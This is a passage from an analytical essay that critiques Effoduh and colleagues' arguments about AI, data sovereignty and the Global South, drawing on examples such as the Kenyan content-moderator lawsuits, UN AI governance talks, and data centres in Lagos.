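A threat could still work without leaving a trace in the case law, for example if a ministry dropped a bill after a letter from a company's lawyers. To find such cases, researchers would have to look through ministry files or interview officials. Effoduh and colleagues mention a more ordinary kind of pressure: when some African countries considered making foreign firms store user data locally, technology lobbyists argued that this would raise costs and stifle innovation. The argument may also apply better to trade agreements than to investment treaties. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars its members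 from requiring companies to keep their computers in the country as a condition of doing business there. No African state belongs to it, but a similar clause in an African trade deal would support the argument.

The claim about intellectual property is stronger. World Trade Organization rules require members to protect software and trade secrets, but give much less protection to raw facts, such as the contents of a health record. The company behind the diagnosis app could stop a Kenyan hospital from copying its model, while the hospital that supplied the records would have no claim to the profits unless it had negotiated one. The rules don't prevent a hospital from negotiating, or a state from requiring it to. Uganda and other countries that the UN classes as least developed also have until July 2034 to apply most of these rules.

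Effoduh's position on intellectual property is not entirely clear. Effoduh and Mudeyi criticise the WTO's rules for favouring companies in the North, but in another article Effoduh and colleagues advise governments to protect intellectual property to attract foreign research laboratories. A government could do this and still bargain hard over data, but neither article explains how it should combine the two.

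### Is data the new oil?

Effoduh and Mudeyi think it apt to call data "the new oil" because companies extract both. But data can be copied and reused, unlike oil that has been burned or gold that colonial mining companies took away. If the app company copies a million scans from a hospital, the hospital still has them, and a university in Nairobi could train a second model on them.

However, only someone who has the files can copy them. In the diagnosis example, images go from the patient's phone to the company's servers, and the health ministry never gets a copy. Even if it did, it would need computing power to train a model. According to Effoduh and colleagues, Africa has under 1% of the world's data-centre capacity but 18% of its population. Profit can also be exclusive, because the first company to win regulatory approval and hospital contracts may leave little business for a second.

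Free copying can even help the stronger party. Masakhane, a collective of African AI researchers that Effoduh and colleagues praise, openly shares datasets and models for African languages. A student in Kampala can use them, but so can a company with far more computing power. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* uses the term "openwashing" for a related practice, in which large technology firms use open-source licences to obtain local people's work without paying for it.

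The oil comparison is therefore right about who earns the money, but it misstates the country's loss. The country loses income it might have earned, and how much depends on whether anyone there could have used the data. Because data can be copied, governments can also demand a copy without taking anything away from the company, which was never possible with oil.

### Moderators and data labellers in Kenya

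Labour differs from data because nobody can copy or return a worker's time. Content moderators review posts that may break a platform's rules, including videos of killings and child abuse, and decide whether to remove them. Data labellers tag text or images so that AI models can learn from them. Effoduh and Mudeyi conflate the two jobs when they say that Kenyan moderators review graphic content "to train AI systems". Moderators' decisions can be used for training, but the main lawsuits concern people who moderated posts to keep Facebook usable.

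Many of them worked in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor based in California. Salami reports that Sama had about 200 Kenyan moderators and that some earned as little as $1.50 an hour. She also describes complaints of trauma, low pay and abrupt dismissal from people in Nairobi who did similar work for OpenAI's ChatGPT. A December 2024 Guardian article, which Effoduh and Mudeyi link to, reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. The moderators submitted the diagnoses in their lawsuit. Sama says it followed Kenyan law and provided mental health services, according to The Star's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

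Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. About 180 others sued in March 2023, after Meta changed contractors and some 260 moderators lost their jobs. They say they were dismissed for trying to organise a union and that the new contractor, Majorel, then refused to consider them, as MyJoyOnline reported. The two petitions also include allegations of human trafficking, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

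The moderators won an interim ruling in June 2023. A Kenyan judge found that their redundancy was a sham and ordered that their jobs and pay continue until the full hearing, according to Foxglove (2023), a British campaign group that supports them. He also ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care, as *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling* recounts. But the moderators said the wages never came, and in December another judge found that Meta had not deliberately defied the order, DW reported.

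Meta also argued that Kenyan courts could not try it because it is not registered in the country. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* put the compensation sought at $1.6 billion, which would be more than $8 million for each plaintiff. Conflict of Laws gives the same figure for a fund sought in a different case against Meta, over hateful posts in Ethiopia, so somebody may have confused the two cases.

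The labour court postponed its next rulings in February 2026. In April it allowed the case to proceed to full hearings and refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the dispute was still open in November, when the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. More than four years after Motaung sued, no court has decided whether the main allegations are true.

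Defenders of outsourcing point out that such jobs can pay more than the local alternatives, but the evidence is mixed. In its January 2023 investigation of Sama's work for OpenAI, TIME reported that the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, almost exactly what the lowest-paid moderators earned. But many Kenyans work informally for less than any legal minimum, and $1.50 may look good to them. The jobs matter to Nairobi, where Sama announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 1,108 people after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

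A decent wage would not, however, answer the moderators' other complaints that they lacked proper psychiatric care and lost their jobs for organising. The useful comparison is with the same job plus counselling, not with unemployment. Leaving was also harder for some than the defence assumes. Many moderators came from other African countries, and BHRRC, which tracks human rights claims against companies, cites a Kenyan report that migrant moderators would have to leave Kenya if they were dismissed.

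This is still quite different from colonial labour, which governments often obtained through force or through taxes that people could pay only by working for settlers. The moderators applied for their jobs, though a finding of trafficking would make the two more alike. Effoduh and Mudeyi could say more about a problem that Sama's layoffs suggest. If Kenya alone requires counselling and limits on exposure to violent material, a client can move the work to a country that doesn't. An international minimum standard would make moving less attractive, so labour supports the case for international rules better than anything in the argument about investment treaties.

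### African governments and elites

Effoduh also blames African governments. He and Mudeyi write that data governance is "an afterthought" in many states of the Global South, with weak rules, underfunded regulators and too little expertise. They add that AI surveillance in Africa and Asia often serves "domestic elites" as well as foreign powers. Effoduh and colleagues note that several African governments have bought facial recognition systems, often from foreign vendors or with foreign loans, without clear laws against misuse. They warn that secretive purchasing can lead to overpriced contracts for officials' cronies.

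Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side. A report on Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa by the Global Centre on AI Governance puts more weight on the companies' strength. Khusoko (2026) summed up the report's message as saying that Africa has enough laws but lacks power.

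Local complicity does not refute the comparison with colonialism, since Britain ruled much of Nigeria through local chiefs. But it makes international law a smaller part of the explanation, because a government that wants the outsourcing contracts or the facial recognition cameras has its own reason not to regulate them, whether or not a treaty stops it.

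## What he proposes, and whether it would work

Some of Effoduh's proposals would need most of the world's governments to agree, while a few health ministries could carry out others on their own. He wrote nearly all of them with colleagues. The most far-reaching are in the 2025 article, where Effoduh and Mudeyi ask for data sovereignty to become a principle of international law, for more cooperation on AI within Africa and across the Global South, and for lawyers to stop treating technology as neutral. Data sovereignty means a state's or people's right to control data generated in its territory and to share in the income from it.

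### The precedent of oil and minerals

Effoduh and Mudeyi model data sovereignty on sovereignty over natural resources. When many states became independent, foreign companies held decades-long mining and oil rights that earlier rulers had granted. In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth, and that a state may nationalise foreign property in the public interest if it pays appropriate compensation. The declaration was not binding, but states wrote a version of it into the two main human rights treaties of 1966. In 2005 the International Court of Justice called permanent sovereignty over natural resources a principle of customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.

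Data could follow the same route, though it is less clear what a state would gain. A government can already regulate companies that collect data on its territory. The principle might help it defend such a law before investment arbitrators, but would do little about data that has already left the country. A company with copies of Kenyan scans on a server in Virginia can keep using them. Effoduh and Mudeyi also want the South to demand "full control over the economic benefits derived from data". That would require working out how much of a model's earnings came from those scans, and there is no reliable way to do that.

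Genetic resources are a closer precedent, which Effoduh and Mudeyi do not use. Under a 1992 biodiversity treaty, states have sovereign rights over the genetic material of their plants and animals, and many require foreign companies to share the profits from using it. But laboratories increasingly worked from published gene sequences, which anyone can copy, so they did not need the state's permission. In 2024 the treaty's members agreed on a fund to which large companies that use such sequences should pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, though payment is in effect voluntary. A similar fund for AI would avoid the need to trace each scan, but states would have to make companies pay into it.

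### Sovereignty for whom?

A government that controls its citizens' data can also use it against them. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu describe what happened when young Kenyans protested against a tax bill in June 2024. Networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags and AI-generated pictures, some showing protesters with Russian flags. The government ordered an internet shutdown, and Kenya's human rights commission has recorded 82 detentions since that month. If a messaging company has to keep its records in Nairobi, the police can demand them from staff who live there, whereas they usually have to go through a foreign legal process to get records held in Ireland.

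Effoduh is aware of the danger. He and Mudeyi want their approach to be "human rights-centered" as well as "sovereignty-driven". *Toward a trustworthy and inclusive data governance policy* (Effoduh, Akpudo and Kong, 2024) calls for an independent data ombudsman because the government is usually a country's largest data processor. But the government would also have to appoint and fund the ombudsman.

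It would be safer to give the right to peoples, as the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights does with natural resources. In 2001 the African Commission found that Nigeria had violated this right by letting oil companies devastate the land of the Ogoni people in the Niger Delta. A community could make a similar complaint about its data. But the Commission can only recommend remedies, and the Ogoni were still waiting for a proper clean-up many years later.

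Effoduh and Mudeyi wrongly attribute Nigeria's local storage rules to its 2019 Data Protection Regulation. Those rules are mainly in separate guidelines on local content in the technology industry, which the government first issued in 2013. The regulation let companies send personal data abroad if the destination protected it adequately or an exception applied, such as the person's consent. The article is also wrong that local storage ensures Nigerians benefit more directly, since a foreign company can rent a server in Lagos, train its model there and keep the profit.

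### Cooperation within Africa and across the South

Local storage rules can also hinder cooperation among African countries. Afronomicslaw's *The Informal Economy and African-Language AI in the AfCFTA Digital Trade Regime* gives the example of Farmerline, whose voice-based AI has reached more than a million farmers in 26 countries without requiring them to read a colonial language. If each country required local storage, Farmerline might need servers in all 26. The digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area commits members, with exceptions, to let data cross their borders. African governments could reconcile local control with cross-border data flows by controlling data jointly, but each would have to give up some sovereignty.

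Effoduh and Mudeyi give rather weak examples from elsewhere. They cite a network of "smart cities" in Southeast Asia, which mostly deals with urban services, and a joint fund between India and Singapore, which is one of the world's richest countries. Their link for the fund appears to lead to an item about Imperial College London.

China now offers a bigger alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Joining may give an African state a second supplier to bargain with. But Effoduh and Mudeyi name both China and the United States among the countries that dominate AI, so membership would not provide the independence they want.

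Funding is a more basic problem. In a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the African Observatory on Responsible AI describes African initiatives that start from nothing, run out of money and collapse, only for the next one to do the same. It prefers strengthening existing bodies to creating new ones. Effoduh took part in the consultations behind the submission but may not endorse all of it.

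### Two kinds of neutrality

The technological neutrality that Effoduh and Mudeyi attack is the belief that a tool carries nobody's assumptions. Lawyers also use the phrase for rules that treat all technologies alike if they do the same job. The United States meant something like the legal sense in November 2026, when it complained that a UN draft favoured particular technologies, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

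A legislator can reject the first kind of neutrality and keep the second, for example by requiring every face-matching system, whatever its design, to work equally well on dark and light skin. The African Commission came close to this in 2021, when it resolved that imported technologies should be adjusted to African needs. Its resolution is not binding, but any African parliament could turn it into a testing requirement.

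### Seats under a UN treaty

Effoduh and Mudeyi want an international AI treaty to guarantee the Global South fair representation in the bodies that set AI standards. They write that the United Nations "has recently called for" such a treaty, but it had not. Their link appears to lead to the draft of a March 2024 General Assembly resolution, which is much weaker than a call for a treaty. In it, the Assembly urged governments, companies and others to develop approaches to regulating AI, as Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports.

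No general AI treaty was under negotiation at the UN by December 2026. The Global Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries to Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, but its purpose is to exchange practices and views. It meets again in New York in May 2027. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

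Russia's UN draft, which the United States opposed in November, would only affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. It still split the committee, with 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have gone further. On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start drawing up rules, and they have two years to finish. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that more than 100 countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. It is still undecided whether the rules will be binding.

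A binding treaty on AI already exists outside the UN. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened it for signature in 2024, and non-members can join. Eleven non-members, including Argentina, Japan and the United States, helped negotiate it, but no African state did. The treaty illustrates Effoduh and Mudeyi's complaint better than the OECD principles do, because it creates legal obligations.

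Even a successful UN treaty might not change standard-setting much. Many technical standards for AI come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private federation of national standards bodies, and a treaty between governments would not bind it. Any full member of ISO can already join its AI committee and vote, but many countries lack engineers who can spend weeks a year on drafts while somebody pays their salaries and fares.

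Zambia made a similar point about the UN when it abstained in November, saying that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue. The African Observatory asks for travel funds, sessions in African cities and public reports on whose input shaped the final decisions. None of this needs a treaty, and the UN's scientific panel didn't need one either. According to Tombe and Kilungu, eight of the panel's 40 members are African, which is 20%, a little above Africa's share of the world's population.

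### A duty to close the gap

In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh and colleagues try to use international law, which he and Mudeyi mostly attack. The journal volume is dated 2024, but they cite a web page they last visited in November 2025, so they finished the paper after *TWAILing AI Governance* came out. They argue that rich countries have a duty to help close the AI divide under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined.

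Under Article 2(1), each state must use as much of its available resources as it can to fulfil the treaty's rights over time, both alone and "through international assistance and co-operation". Article 15 includes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. If AI counts as scientific progress, people in Chad have a right to benefit from it, and Canada, as a party, has promised to cooperate. But Article 15 also protects authors' material interests in their work. IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice's *Joint Submission to the Call for Input* (2025) complains that debate about AI and cultural rights is too narrow and focuses partly on this protection.

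Rich states have long disputed that the promise obliges them to help any particular country. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant wrote in 1990 that cooperation is an obligation of all states, especially those able to assist others, but its interpretations are not binding. When governments negotiated a complaints procedure in the 2000s, Britain, Canada, France and others called such help an important moral obligation but not a legal entitlement. A 2024 United Nations report on AI describes international solidarity as "a principle of international law", but that does not settle what any one state owes.

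The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it. Even on the most generous reading, neither article specifies how much Canada would owe Chad, or in what form. A narrower duty, to stop one's own companies from doing harm abroad, is easier to defend. Article 2(1) binds African governments too, although Oamen and Adekanle (2024) observe in *Taxation and the Realisation of Socioeconomic Rights in Africa* that these governments often plead a lack of resources.

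The philosophical support is also weaker than it looks. Effoduh and colleagues draw on John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. But Rawls meant this for a single society, and later rejected a worldwide version in favour of a limited duty to help poor societies establish decent institutions. Effoduh and colleagues also cite Robert Nozick to support their claim that the South should get a meaningful share of AI's benefits, but Nozick thought people who had acquired their property fairly owed no such share to others. Nozick's principle that people should make good past injustices would suit an argument about colonialism better.

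### A data centre in Lagos

Effoduh and colleagues turn the duty into four tests: who gets the benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in standards, and whether the project builds local capacity. Their example of data centres in Lagos is a good case for applying these tests. The city struggles to supply clean water, and about a dozen data centres there need cooling. In one wealthy district, where overpumping has let salt water into the ground, the centres may have made shortages worse. Effoduh and colleagues rely on a press report from November 2023 and do not say how much water the centres use.

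Suppose a foreign company opens another one and draws 200,000 litres of groundwater a day, enough for 4,000 people at 50 litres each.

- **Benefits:** Nigerian banks and hospitals get faster computing, and the state gets some tax. The owners take most of the profit, and a data centre employs few people once it is running. Effoduh and colleagues suggest reserving part of the capacity for schools and government at a discount.
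- **Costs:** Neighbours whose boreholes turn salty have to buy water from tankers. Cooling with air would spare the water but usually takes more electricity, which in Lagos often means burning more diesel.
- **Voice in standards:** The usual international measure divides the water a centre uses by the energy its computers consume. It makes no difference whether the water comes from a wet region or a failing aquifer. Nigerian engineers could push to change that, but the neighbours would gain more from a hearing before anyone grants the permit.
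- **Capacity:** The project does well if Nigerians learn to design and run such centres, and badly if they only guard the gate.

The tests direct attention to the neighbours, whom investment promotion might overlook. They do not determine how much free computing for a university would compensate for a well turned salty. A sensible permit would set a hard limit on water use and leave the other terms to negotiation. The Lagos authorities could already impose such a permit under Nigerian law, whether or not the Covenant binds Canada.

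The same is largely true of the article's policy tools. Effoduh and colleagues want data centres near renewable power, such as a solar plant that also supplies the surrounding community, and "blended finance", in which public money takes on some of the risk to attract private investors. They cite an estimate that giving everyone in Africa access to electricity by 2030 would cost $25 billion a year, about 1% of the world's energy investment. The World Bank and the African Development Bank already have a programme to connect 300 million people by then.

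They also recommend phased access to computing power, organised participation in standards bodies and the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They are encouraged by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported training a leading model for about $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. But a university in Accra that downloads an open model pays for neither. It can keep using the version it has, though it still depends on foreign firms to release the next one.

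### Epistemic sovereignty and Ubuntu

Epistemic sovereignty is a society's power to govern technology by its own knowledge, values and legal traditions. In his 2026 article, Effoduh proposes it as the alternative to copying foreign rules, and draws particularly on Ubuntu, a southern African ethic according to which people become persons through their relationships with others. Ubuntu might favour counting someone's record in a savings group towards their credit score. In data protection, it might require a company to get consent from a village as well as from each villager before collecting their genetic data. It is less clear what should happen if the village agrees but one woman refuses.

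Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, argues that Ubuntu does not offer a "clear, coherent and practicable" framework for AI. He also finds that African governments and regional bodies rarely refer to it in their AI initiatives, and he wants African institutions to define an African AI ethics. The objection is serious because a developer cannot test software against the idea that persons exist through others. However, "fairness" and "human dignity" are just as vague until somebody applies them, and judges have already applied Ubuntu. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several of its members used Ubuntu to interpret a written bill of rights. It could guide judges in the same way on AI if a parliament first passed an AI law for them to interpret.

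Ubuntu also fits awkwardly with Effoduh's national cases, Morocco and Nigeria, since neither is in the region the ethic comes from. For Morocco, it would be another imported framework. Effoduh allows for this by calling for plural knowledge systems, but a continental rule would have to specify which one prevails when they conflict.

### Data policy, elections and public purchasing

The 2024 article with Ugochukwu Akpudo and Jude Kong is aimed mainly at African governments. Effoduh and colleagues advise them to:

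1. assess their own priorities, strengths and weaknesses before they legislate;
2. put people's rights at the centre of data rules;
3. align those rules with African human rights law;
4. limit their reliance on AI in areas such as policing and immigration;
5. use representative data, and buy foreign systems openly where no local ones exist.

Their fourth and boldest idea is to treat powerful AI systems in law enforcement, education and employment as an "unacceptable" risk until there is enough domestic data for the systems to work properly. Although they warn against importing rules, they take the risk categories from the EU and say that Africans "must follow suit" in being strict. Moving these uses into a stricter category because African data is scarce is a good example of borrowing a rule and adapting it.

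Several countries have adopted parts of this agenda, but for their own reasons. Nigeria's 2023 Data Protection Act, for instance, created a commission with enforcement powers before the article came out. The project the article presents as an example is the Africa–Canada consortium that all three authors belonged to, so it is not an independent test of their ideas.

Effoduh also co-wrote two international policy briefs, each after a week-long retreat in Rome. The University of Ottawa's *AI in the Ballot Box* (2025), written with six others, recommends that governments establish "International AI Electoral Trustkeepers" and protocols for dealing with cross-border interference. Such a body could have been useful in Romania, where the constitutional court in December 2024 annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of online manipulation, and many voters distrusted the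 decision.

A group of governments could set one up, or the African Union could attach it to its existing election observers. Neither appears to have done so by December 2026. Its main weakness would be that, like election observers generally, it would need an invitation. Kenya's government might welcome help against foreign deepfakes, but it would be unlikely to welcome an inquiry into the accounts that praised its own tax bill.

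Collective purchasing looks more promising. In *Governing with AI* (2026), Régis, Martin-Bariteau, Adams, Effoduh and four others recommend that public authorities buy AI together to gain bargaining power over vendors. African states have bought medicine this way. In 2021 the African Union's vaccine trust ordered 220 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine for the Union's member states, although deliveries were slow. No group of African governments is known to have bought AI together.

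Ten health ministries that each want software to read ultrasound scans could negotiate one contract. They could require the company to test the software on local patients, give them a copy of any data it collects, and train the midwives who explain the results. A company that would ignore these demands from Malawi alone might accept them from ten countries, and the ministries would not need a treaty or American consent.

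The danger is that ten countries would then depend on one supplier, and a corrupt deal would cost ten times as much. Effoduh, Akpudo and Kong's advice on purchasing would help. They recommend publishing the terms, and insisting on open licences and systems that work with other companies' systems so that a ministry can leave its supplier.
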